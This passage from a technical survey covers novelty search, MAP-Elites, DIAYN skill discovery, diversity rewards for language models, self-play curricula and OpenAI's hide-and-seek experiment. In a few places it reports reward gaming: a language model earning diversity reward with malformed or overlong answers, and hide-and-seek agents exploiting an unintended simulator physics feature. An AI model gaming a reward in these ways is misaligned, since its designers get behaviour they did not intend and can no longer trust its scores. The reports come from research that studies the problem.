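Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour to $x$ among the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. The researcher decides what counts as behaviour and how to measure distance. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between two robots' stopping points. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 2 units away scores 3, while one whose neighbours stopped 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. The second robot is more likely to reproduce, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the program adds its behaviour to the archive. The archive discourages the population from drifting back to places it has already tried. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

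In the experiment, a small evolved neural network steered each robot. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the same algorithm rewarded for stopping close to the goal, and with random selection. They ran each method 40 times per maze. The hard maze had a dead end near the goal, so a successful robot had to head away from the goal before reaching it.

| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
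|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third of the 56,334 that goal-based search needed. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found a similar gap in an even more deceptive maze, which goal-based search solved in none of 100 runs and novelty search solved in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent trends, solved it in 67.

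Novelty search's success in the hard maze depended partly on the walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the goal-based search. A robot could now stop somewhere new just by crossing the open ground in a slightly different direction, whereas inside the closed maze it had to get better at avoiding walls. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) makes the general point that in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that lead to nothing useful. The number of measurements matters less, since recording each robot's position 200 times per run, instead of once at the end, did not significantly slow the search in the closed maze.

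The choice of behaviour measure can also hide stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley tried defining behaviour as the robot's distance from the goal, which treats robots in different parts of the maze as identical if they are equally far away. With this measure, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to find simple behaviours before complex ones. They describe a two-legged robot that at first only falls over. Once it has fallen in a few different ways, it can only do something new by staying up a little longer, and eventually by walking. In their simulation, controllers evolved for novelty walked significantly farther than controllers evolved with an explicit objective. But Lehman and Stanley say that part of the ordering came from NEAT, the algorithm that evolved the networks, which starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes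 and connections. Because they used NEAT throughout, the experiments do not show how much of the order novelty alone would produce.

### How MAP-Elites turns one solution into another's parent

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind, whereas novelty search does not try to improve the behaviours it collects. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites, in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

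The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid. Each cell of the grid stores the fastest robot found so far with that combination of height and weight, called the elite. After filling some cells with random designs, the program repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its elite.
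2. Test the copy to measure its speed, height and weight.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its own height and weight, if that cell is empty or the copy is faster than the current elite. Otherwise, discard it.

A mutated copy can land in a different cell from its parent. Suppose the best tall, light robot moves at 2 metres a minute and the best tall, heavy one at 5. A mutation removes a block from the heavy robot, and the result is still tall but now light, and moves at 4. It replaces the old light robot, even though small changes to that robot might never have produced anything faster than 2. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. A slow robot can also lead to a better one, because it survives as long as it is the fastest in its cell, and a later mutation can turn it into a better robot in another cell.

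Any curriculum that default MAP-Elites produces is implicit, because the algorithm picks parents at random and never measures difficulty. People choose the features, so they decide which differences count. In *DEI* (2026), for example, a language model writes small programs that compete for control of a computer's memory. The archive sorts them by how much memory they touch and by their length multiplied by how long they survive.

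Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites found better networks over 20 runs than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They described their data as preliminary.

### Tracing the ancestry of a solution

Better results from a diverse search don't prove the stepping-stone argument, because a broad search might do better simply by having more chances to start in a good region. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at where the successful solutions came from.

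Much of the evidence covers only the end result. Lehman and Stanley counted solved mazes and plotted where the robots stopped. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) showed in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* that quality-diversity search is far better than objective-based search at recreating images that people had evolved by hand. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists many cases, from soft robots to reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, in which these algorithms found a better overall solution than a conventional search, and suggests that better exploration may explain these results.

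Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in the retina experiment. Most had parents in the same region of the grid, and none in their sample had a parent more than half the grid away. But when they followed four randomly chosen elites back through their ancestors, the lineages often took long paths through many regions. Four lineages show that such paths exist, but they are too few to show how much the paths contribute.

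In the most thorough study, *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) evolved simulated robots of up to 20 modules and rewarded them for distance travelled. They compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that selected only for distance and with one that treated diversity as an extra objective. They ran each algorithm 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run, and MAP-Elites produced the best robots.

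They then reconstructed the ancestry of every robot in the final populations and counted the body types in it. Robots from MAP-Elites had the most varied ancestors. The algorithm with a diversity objective also produced a fairly wide range of robots, but their ancestors varied much less, because it kept different body types in the population without often turning one into another. A varied final population is therefore weak evidence that some body types served as stepping stones to others.

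A statistical model based on the variety and quality of the ancestors explained 91% of the variation in the best robot's performance. That figure probably overstates the effect of variety, because the other predictor was the ancestors' summed performance, and robots that perform well tend to have parents that also perform well.

Nordmoen and colleagues found stronger evidence in a transfer experiment. They moved the evolved populations to two harder terrains with walls and continued evolution for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites again did best. When the other two algorithms started from the MAP-Elites population instead of their own, the differences disappeared. So the advantage came from the robots that MAP-Elites had accumulated, although these were better as well as more varied.

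This version of MAP-Elites favoured parents with high "curiosity" scores. A parent's score rose by 1 when a child earned a place in the archive and fell by 0.5 when a child failed. In an earlier study without this score, Nordmoen and colleagues had found no measurable advantage for MAP-Elites. The score approximates recent progress, so the best ancestry evidence comes from a system whose curriculum is partly designed.

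Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, defined stepping stones more strictly than Nordmoen and colleagues, who had counted any ancestor as one. Nadizar and colleagues represented the search as a network and took into account how often a solution lies on the shortest paths between others. In a robot navigation task, the evidence for stepping stones was clearer in MAP-Elites than in an ordinary genetic algorithm. It was clearest when the controllers had a more direct and local encoding, which suggests that goal switching depends on how the program represents solutions as well as on how it stores them.

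Even a complete family tree cannot show that a detour was necessary, because the search might have found another route. Blocking the detours would be a better test. Mouret and Clune report that Nguyen and colleagues came close to this in 2015 by comparing MAP-Elites with separate searches for each cell, which prevent goal switching. MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell.

### Learning skills that a second network can tell apart

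Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the same policy network instead of producing a lineage of separate policies, so a diversity objective needs another way to hold several behaviours at once. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, which gives one policy network an extra input $z$, a number that identifies the skill it should perform.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill at random, and the policy follows it until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(z|s)$ that skill $z$ led to state $s$. The policy earns reward for visiting states that reveal which skill it is using. These states are also easier for the discriminator to classify, so the two networks cooperate.

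The reward comes from information theory. The entropy $H$ of a quantity measures how uncertain it is. Eysenbach and colleagues want to maximise

$$F = H(Z) - H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)$$

where $Z$ is the skill, $S$ the state and $A$ the action. The first term is already at its maximum if the program draws every skill equally often. The second becomes less negative as states reveal more about the skill, and the third is larger when each skill acts more randomly. The learning algorithm handles the third term separately. The first two can be rewritten as an average over skills and the states they visit:

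$$H(Z) - H(Z|S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z|s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

The true probability $p(z|s)$ is too hard to compute, because it depends on every skill and state. Replacing it with the discriminator's estimate gives a value that is never higher than the true one, so the policy can safely maximise this lower bound. The reward at each step is therefore

$$r = \log q(z|s) - \log p(z)$$

With 50 equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 1/50. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability $q(z|s)$ of 0.5, the reward is $\log 0.5 - \log(1/50) = \log 25$, or about 3.2 using natural logarithms. If it gives every skill the same probability, $q(z|s)$ is also 1/50 and the reward is 0. If it gives the correct skill a probability of 1, the reward is $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

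The term $-\log p(z)$ is the same at every step, but it still affects behaviour. Without it, the reward could never be positive, and the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible.

DIAYN learned varied movements without any task reward. A simulated half cheetah ran forwards and backwards at different speeds and did flips. A four-legged ant jumped and walked in curves, though none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. In two classic control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving a car up a hill, some of the skills solved the task.

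These skills do not come in a fixed order, since DIAYN draws them all equally often and trains them in parallel. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, instead learned how often to draw each skill, and soon practised only a handful because the more distinctive ones kept getting more training. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) argue in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that some skills must come before others. For example, a robot learns to grasp an object before it learns to put it in a box.

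An order can still arise within a skill. In one test, the agent started in a hallway that led to a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway, where the discriminator could not easily separate them, and spread out in the room. The agent had learned to pass through states with little reward to reach states with more.

The best evidence that DIAYN's skills are useful comes from harder tasks that build on them. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a controller to choose a skill, run it for a fixed number of steps and then choose again. With it, the cheetah learned to jump hurdles and the ant to visit five waypoints in order. Both did better than agents trained by standard algorithms or with an exploration bonus called VIME. The skills were useful intermediate skills for these tasks, but the researchers had chosen to train them before the task, so that part of the curriculum was designed. In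 a separate test, starting from a DIAYN skill made ordinary training faster, although the comparison didn't count the steps spent learning the skills.

### Skills that differ only in trivial ways

DIAYN's reward depends only on whether the discriminator can identify the skill. Fifty skills that each hold one leg at a slightly different angle could earn the full 3.9 per step, as much as fifty skills that run to different parts of a field, if the discriminator can distinguish the angles. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference can make two skills distinguishable. They rely on random actions to push skills apart, since a skill that moves about randomly needs more space to remain recognisable. This worked well enough for the cheetah to run, but *COLLIE* (2026) notes that maximising mutual information, $H(Z) - H(Z|S)$, does not encourage exploration and may produce static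 behaviours.

Later methods reward distance as well as difference. In the usual version, a network $\phi$ turns each state into a point, each skill $z$ is a direction, and the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z, \qquad \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le d(s, s')$$

The constraint stops the network from making a small movement look large. If $d$ is distance in metres and $z$ has length 1, a skill that moves the robot one centimetre earns at most 0.01, and one that moves it ten metres can earn up to 10. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the method LSD uses ordinary distance between states, while METRA uses the time needed to travel between them, which also works when the agent sees only images. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists other options, including distance between language descriptions.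 METRA should lead the agent to learn outward, from nearby states to distant ones, much as a count bonus does. It has the same weakness, since a distant state is not necessarily useful.

Other researchers add information about which behaviours people want. DoDont uses demonstrations, and *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains on recorded reference motions. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) aims for skills that change chosen features of the environment with few side effects. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) applied a similar idea to evolution by letting a person pick promising candidates during novelty search. These additions make sense when people know what a good skill looks like, as they do with natural walking. They are harder to reconcile with the stepping-stone argument, because a person who judges candidates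 by how promising they look may reject a necessary step that seems to lead away from the goal, like pushing your fingers further into a finger trap to get free.

A quality filter requires less judgement. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) argues that diversity alone is not enough when the search space has no bounds, as in the unenclosed maze, or when the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired behaviour. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) found a related problem in evolving computer programs. Lexicase selection, which picks parents by their results on individual test cases in random order, consistently beat novelty search. A combination of the two raised diversity on one problem from just under 0.80 to over 0.90, but solved that problem less often than lexicase selection alone.

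### Diversity rewards for language models

In RLVR, researchers usually measure variety through pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a model knows two methods, each solving a different half of the problems. If it always uses the same method, pass@k stays at 50% however large k is, whereas a model that alternates can solve every problem in two attempts. *UpSkill* (2026) adapts DIAYN's mutual-information objective to RLVR and connects it mathematically to pass@k.

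A diversity reward for text is easy to exploit. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a model can earn it with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers, which are the textual equivalent of holding a leg at fifty angles. Its reward therefore includes a gate:

$$r = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual}} + \lambda_d\, g\, d + \text{penalties}$$

Here $r_{\text{qual}}$ rewards quality, $d$ measures how different an answer is from the others, and the two $\lambda$ values set the weights. The gate $g$ is 1 if the answer meets a quality threshold for that prompt and 0 otherwise. The penalties apply to length, language and formatting. A nonsensical answer earns nothing for being different, however unusual it is, as long as its quality score falls below the threshold.

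*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) combines quality with a learned measure of whether answers differ in meaning, not just in wording. This improved both quality and novelty on five benchmarks compared with training for quality alone, and in a second setting it raised both pass@1 and pass@k. The increase in pass@1 suggests that variety helped the model find better answers during training, instead of only spreading its guesses more widely. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) derives its bonus from the model's internal activity. On two sets of mathematics problems, its pass@k for k of 2 or more roughly matched or beat that of a method that favours unlikely correct answers.

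*EliteReplay* (2026) brings MAP-Elites into this kind of training. A language model mutates verified solutions, an archive keeps the best one for each type of approach, and the model being trained practises on examples from the archive. Eight rounds of mutation raised the number of occupied archive cells from 1,132 to 2,708. When MAP-Elites and plain sampling each had 72,000 attempts on the same 1,000 questions, pairs of solutions from the MAP-Elites archive used different strategies 66.2% of the time, against 45.5% for plain sampling. Mutating earlier solutions therefore found approaches that the same amount of fresh sampling did not. This is what we would expect from goal switching, but the comparison does not trace which solution led to which.

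On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, increasing the weight of these examples in training from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered pass@1 from 53.4% to 50.3%. Pass@128 stayed between 73.1% and 74.8% and was highest at a weight of 0.05.

Language models can also run the evolutionary search itself by proposing new versions of a program or a text. *LEVI* (2026) tested how much the choice of features matters in a scheduling problem. With weaker features, 77% of the elites fell into two of five families of solutions, and the best score was 49.3. With the full method, the elites spread over four families, but the best score was only about 2% higher, at 50.4.

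An archive can also grow without becoming more varied. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model decides whether each new entry is novel. The archive grew throughout the run, but the average difference in meaning between entries barely changed after about 100 evaluations. This is probably because the model compared each candidate only with its nearest neighbours, so new entries filled gaps in a region the archive already covered.

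*DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to training problems instead of answers. It mutates questions and keeps the best one of each type, to give a language model problems that are challenging but solvable. Because it selects problems partly for their difficulty, the curriculum is designed.

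## Why does a learning opponent act as a curriculum?

Diversity objectives collect different behaviours, but usually for a task that stays the same. When two learners compete, each one's progress changes the other's task. In a simplified penalty kick, the kicker shoots left or right and the keeper saves the ball by diving to the same side. If the keeper dives left 80% of the time, shooting right scores 80% of the time. Once the keeper learns to dive right 80% of the time, the same shot scores only 20% of the time. The kicker now has to learn to shoot left, even though the rules haven't changed.

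In mathematical terms, the opponent is part of the learner's environment. Let $T(s'|s,a,b)$ be the probability, under the rules of the game, of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ when the learner takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$. If the opponent's policy is $\pi_{\text{opp}}$, the learner experiences the average over the opponent's actions:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b|s)\, T(s'|s,a,b)$$

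As *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) points out, a learner facing a fixed opponent policy $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ has an ordinary single-agent decision process. Each update to $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ creates a different one. The paper's method picks a past opponent at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout, so the task changes only between episodes.

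### Why an even match teaches most

A changing task is useful only if the learner can make progress on it. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the learner wins with probability $p$. Its average result is $2p-1$. The square of either result is 1, so the variance of the outcome $z$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = 1 - (2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

This is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.04 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$.

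Variance matters because many algorithms compare each result with the average, then make moves from better-than-average games more likely and moves from worse ones less likely. At $p = 0.01$ the average is −0.98. A loss is only 0.02 below that and changes almost nothing, while a win is 1.98 above it but happens once in a hundred games. At $p = 0.5$ the average is 0, so wins and losses count equally. The match doesn't have to be exactly even, since $p = 0.25$ still gives a variance of 0.75.

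High variance does not guarantee learning. When two people bet on a coin toss, the results have a variance of 1, but the players have nothing to learn because their choices don't affect the result. The formula sets an upper limit on how much of the variation in results better play could explain.

Some systems deliberately favor evenly matched opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that can select past opponents in proportion to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against each one, and *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) applies the same weighting to a card game. An opponent the learner beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time gets 0.09. Like AlphaStar, these systems use designed matchmaking. Plain self-play produces an even match without it, because the same policy plays both sides.

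Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, directly tested the value of an even match. Their simple learning method made a random change to a network's weights and moved the network slightly towards the changed version if that version won. They saved the networks from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of one run and used each as a fixed opponent for new learners. Learning against the weakest was fast at first and tapered off as wins became common, while learning against the strongest was very slow at first and sped up as the win rate rose towards 50%. Learners that played against their own current champion did better than those trained against any of the fixed opponents.

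The result, an average over four runs per condition, fits the variance argument, but it partly follows from the method. The program changed the weights only when the current network lost all its games against the opponent and the altered network won all of its games. That combination is unlikely when either a win or a loss is nearly certain.

### From checkers to chess

Self-play is almost as old as machine learning. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that scored board positions with a weighted sum of features. In self-play, a player called Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while its opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. The play was extremely poor during the first seven games, but by the end of 28 games people were describing the program as a better-than-average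 player. Progress was erratic, and Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it.

An opponent can make a task harder, but the reward determines what the players get better at. Samuel fixed one feature of his checkers program by hand, the advantage in pieces. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

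TD-Gammon started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the program learned elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces and protecting its own, in the first few thousand games, and more sophisticated concepts after several tens of thousands. The best network with no built-in knowledge of strategy reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to an earlier program that had learned from expert games. A later version, with hand-designed features and more training, lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by a single point.

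This is an easy-to-hard order, but the opponent may not be its main cause. Tesauro found that a simple weighted sum of the board inputs could express all the early tactics. Networks often learn the linear part of a problem first, even from a fixed set of examples, so TD-Gammon might have learned in much the same order from a fixed supply of games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to chess, shogi and Go with AlphaZero, which received only the rules and a result of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of each game. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

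AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best player so far and replaced that player only when a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and always used the latest network. By the working test in the first section, AlphaGo Zero's curriculum was slightly designed, while AlphaZero's was implicit.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, attributes the speed of AlphaGo Zero's learning to this easy-to-hard curriculum, which begins with an opponent as weak as the learner. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because these programs also search ahead when choosing moves. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the search makes each new game slightly better than the games the network has been learning from. The network therefore has better moves to imitate as well as a better opponent, and its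 match results don't show how much each contributes.

### Four contests between simulated bodies

In board games, a player can make any legal move from the start. A body has to learn to move before it can carry out a strategy. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, asked whether competition could teach physical skills too. They used two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17, in four one-against-one contests:

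| Contest | How an agent wins | Skills that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reaches the goal on the far side before its opponent | Ants blocked and used their legs to topple each other; humanoids ran fast and tried to recover from collisions |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner gets across, or the blocker stops it and stays standing | The blocker raised a hand; the runner eventually learned to duck |
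| Sumo | Knocks its opponent down or pushes it out of the ring | Humanoids took a stable stance and struck with their heads; one learned to charge, and its opponent to step aside at the edge |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker scores, or the defender prevents it | The kicker kicked high and feinted left and right; the defender used its hands and legs |

The winner usually gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. Both agents lost 1,000 points if a Sumo bout ended in a draw or neither runner reached its goal, so the contests were not strictly zero-sum.

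The reward had no term for ducking or feinting. The raised hand and the duck look like a challenge and a response, as we would expect in an autocurriculum. However, Bansal and colleagues identified these skills by watching the agents and did not measure when each one appeared or whether it depended on an earlier one. Different random starting points also often led to somewhat different behaviour.

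They also tested a humanoid trained in Sumo in simulated wind, with no opponent present. In the weakest wind, it lasted 372 steps on average before falling or leaving the ring, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. Sumo practice evidently improved balance, but the other humanoid had trained for a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent.

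### A hand-made start

Bansal and colleagues call the curriculum that comes from competition "natural", but it did not work from the beginning. A humanoid that moves at random falls over, and a kicker that cannot walk almost never scores. The agents therefore began with a dense reward, one that they received at every step, for basic movement. In Sumo it paid them for staying upright and close to the centre of the ring, with deductions for effort and impacts. In Run to Goal it also paid for forward speed. The full reward at step $t$ was

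$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the movement reward, $R$ is the result of the contest, and $\mathbb{I}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the final step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend. Halfway through this decline, the movement reward and the contest result each had a weight of one half. The decline typically took 10–15% of training, and after that the reward depended only on the contest result.

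Without the movement reward, the agents could not find the contest reward. To check whether the movement reward also explained the later skills, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents with both rewards throughout. In Sumo and in both roles of Kick and Defend, these agents lost clearly to those whose movement reward had faded. In Sumo, they learned only to stand and move towards the centre. The defender learned to stay on its feet but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

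This ablation shows that the movement reward has to fade, because otherwise agents settle for collecting it. Both groups trained against learning opponents, so the ablation doesn't measure how much the opponent contributed.

Bansal and colleagues also designed a second part of the curriculum, which continued alongside the competition. The kicker never learned to kick when the ball and the agents started in widely varying positions, but with fixed positions it learned to kick from only one spot. The researchers therefore started with a little variation and gradually added more.

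A drone-racing experiment comes closer to isolating the opponent's effect. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained simulated drones with the same sparse reward, either alone or against a rival that was also learning. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. On the harder track, which had obstacles, the drone trained alone completed none of its 50 three-lap runs. Drones trained against a rival won an average of 91% of their races across four track layouts and three kinds of opponent. Their margin was smallest on the simpler open track, where they won 62% of races against the drone trained alone on the same reward.

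The two rivals took turns in the lead during training, as expected if each kept raising the standard for the other. Drones that have flown with other drones before have an advantage in races, so some of the wins may reflect that experience instead of better flying. But the failure on the obstacle track happened with no other drone present.

### Old opponents or new ones

Agents may learn most from even matches, but always facing an opponent's latest version can make matches uneven. Bansal and colleagues found that when ant agents in Run to Goal trained this way, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was more stable when each agent faced randomly chosen old versions of its opponent.

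They then varied how far back the opponents came from. If $v$ is the number of the latest version, the program drew opponents from $\mathrm{Uniform}(\delta v, v)$. At version 1,000, $\delta = 1$ selects only the latest opponent, $\delta = 0.5$ selects from versions 500 to 1,000, and $\delta = 0$ selects from the whole history. Agents trained on Sumo with each setting then fought one another. The table shows their average results, with draws making up the remainder:

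| $\delta$ | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (latest only) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| 0.0 (whole history) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both bodies. The best setting was 0.5 for the humanoid and 0.0 for the ant. Bansal and colleagues suggest that even an ant moving at random is a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. An agent is almost certain to beat that humanoid, so the variance in outcomes is close to zero and the agent learns nothing from the game.

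The poor result for the latest opponent needs a different explanation, since in self-play that opponent should be close to an even match. Bansal and colleagues observed that agents trained for a long time overfitted, learning to handle one opponent's habits but doing poorly against other opponents. An opponent needs to be unfamiliar as well as strong to expose and exploit an agent's mistakes. Training three policies together and drawing opponents from all of them produced a better humanoid wrestler than training one policy, though it made little difference for the ant.

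*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) found the opposite order in a four-player card game. Patwa used PPO to train one agent against its current policy, one against earlier versions of itself and one against a fixed rule-based player. Each agent then played against three copies of the rule-based player, so an equally good player would win 25% of games. The agent trained against its current policy won 43.5%, the one trained against earlier versions won 40.6%, and the one trained against the rule-based player itself won 37.8%. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps steering games into the same few situations, and that old versions make mistakes the learner can already exploit.

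These differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. The comparison with the fixed opponent is also uneven, because the program learned from all four seats in self-play but from only one seat against the rule-based player. Still, shuffled cards may supply some of the variety that Sumo agents could get only from older opponents, which would explain why the latest opponent worked well here.

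### When competition can teach

Opponents must be comparable in skill, and self-play ensures this only when one policy can play both sides. In Kick and Defend, the kicker and the defender need separate policies, and the rules don't make them improve at the same rate.

The agents must also be able to get a first win, and equal strength doesn't ensure that. Two humanoids that can't walk are evenly matched in Run to Goal, but every contest ends with both losing 1,000 points, so the variance is zero. Backgammon avoids this problem because, as Tesauro notes, the dice and the forward movement of the pieces bring even random games to an end with a winner and a loser, usually within several thousand moves. The drones had an easier start too, because they earned points for passing a gate even when they were behind.

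Finally, the game must contain more strategies to discover. Leibo and colleagues expect competition in a game with few strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, where the curriculum stops. Go has far more strategies, and they report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences used by human experts, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Giving agents objects to use also adds strategies to a game. In hide-and-seek, for example, competition led agents to use tools.

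Even a rich game helps only if the players explore it. Pollack and Blair point out that two evenly matched learners can both avoid correction by playing for draws or repeating one style of game, which they call a "mediocre stable state". They think backgammon largely prevents this because it has no draws and the dice keep leading to new positions. Chess allows draws and has no dice, so AlphaZero's training added randomness to its choice of moves. Variety within each game still doesn't stop a learner from forgetting how to beat earlier opponents, which can leave the players cycling through the same strategies.

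## What did the hide-and-seek experiment show?

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek and recorded when each of six strategies appeared. Most of the strategies were responses to the one before. Bansal and colleagues had earlier seen simulated wrestlers and kickers respond to each other's moves, but did not record when each skill appeared.

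### The rules

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of walls. Agents can move around, drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40%, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every agent receives its team's reward:

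$$r_{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if every hider is out of sight} \\ -1 & \text{if a seeker can see any hider} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{seekers}} = -r_{\text{hiders}}$$

If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 steps and a seeker can see one of them for the other 44, each hider scores 56 and each seeker −56. One visible hider therefore lowers the whole team's score. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the game is zero-sum.

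The reward did not depend on what agents did with boxes or ramps. All agents shared one policy network, which started with random weights and learned through self-play with PPO, but each agent acted on its own observations. Nothing selected opponents or layouts by difficulty, so the curriculum was implicit.

### Six strategies in order

The episode counts below are approximate totals since the start of training, with one game per episode.

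1. Running and chasing: seekers learn to pursue hiders, and hiders learn to run away.
2. Fort building, after 25 million episodes: hiders spend the preparation phase pushing boxes together or against walls, then lock them to make a closed shelter.
3. Ramp use, after 100 million: seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and climb over the wall.
4. Ramp defence, after 110 million: hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
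5. Box surfing, after 380 million: seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. Surf defence: hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter, which leaves the seekers nothing to ride.

Rewards explain much of this order. Seekers have little use for a ramp while the hiders are in the open, and hiders waste preparation time by moving ramps away unless seekers are climbing them. Ramp defence took only 10 million more episodes, probably because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes. Box surfing took another 270 million because a seeker has to complete several unusual moves before any of them earns a reward.

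One could test the autocurriculum explanation directly by stopping the hiders' learning before they could build forts and checking whether the seekers still learned to use ramps. Baker and colleagues report no such test, so the argument that fort building caused the seekers to learn ramp use relies on the order in which the two skills appeared and on the logic of the game.

Reward alone could not have revealed the stages, because average scores may not change if both teams improve at the same rate. OpenAI's own account of the experiment adds that a rating such as Elo, which ranks players by their results, can show that agents beat their older versions, but not whether they did so with a new skill or by improving an old one. The researchers therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When ramp defence appears, for example, the agents have locked more ramps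 by the end of the preparation phase.

### Strategies that exploited the simulator

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing is possible because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves that works even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box can grab it and move both of them. The last two stages therefore depend on a feature of the physics that the researchers had not meant agents to use.

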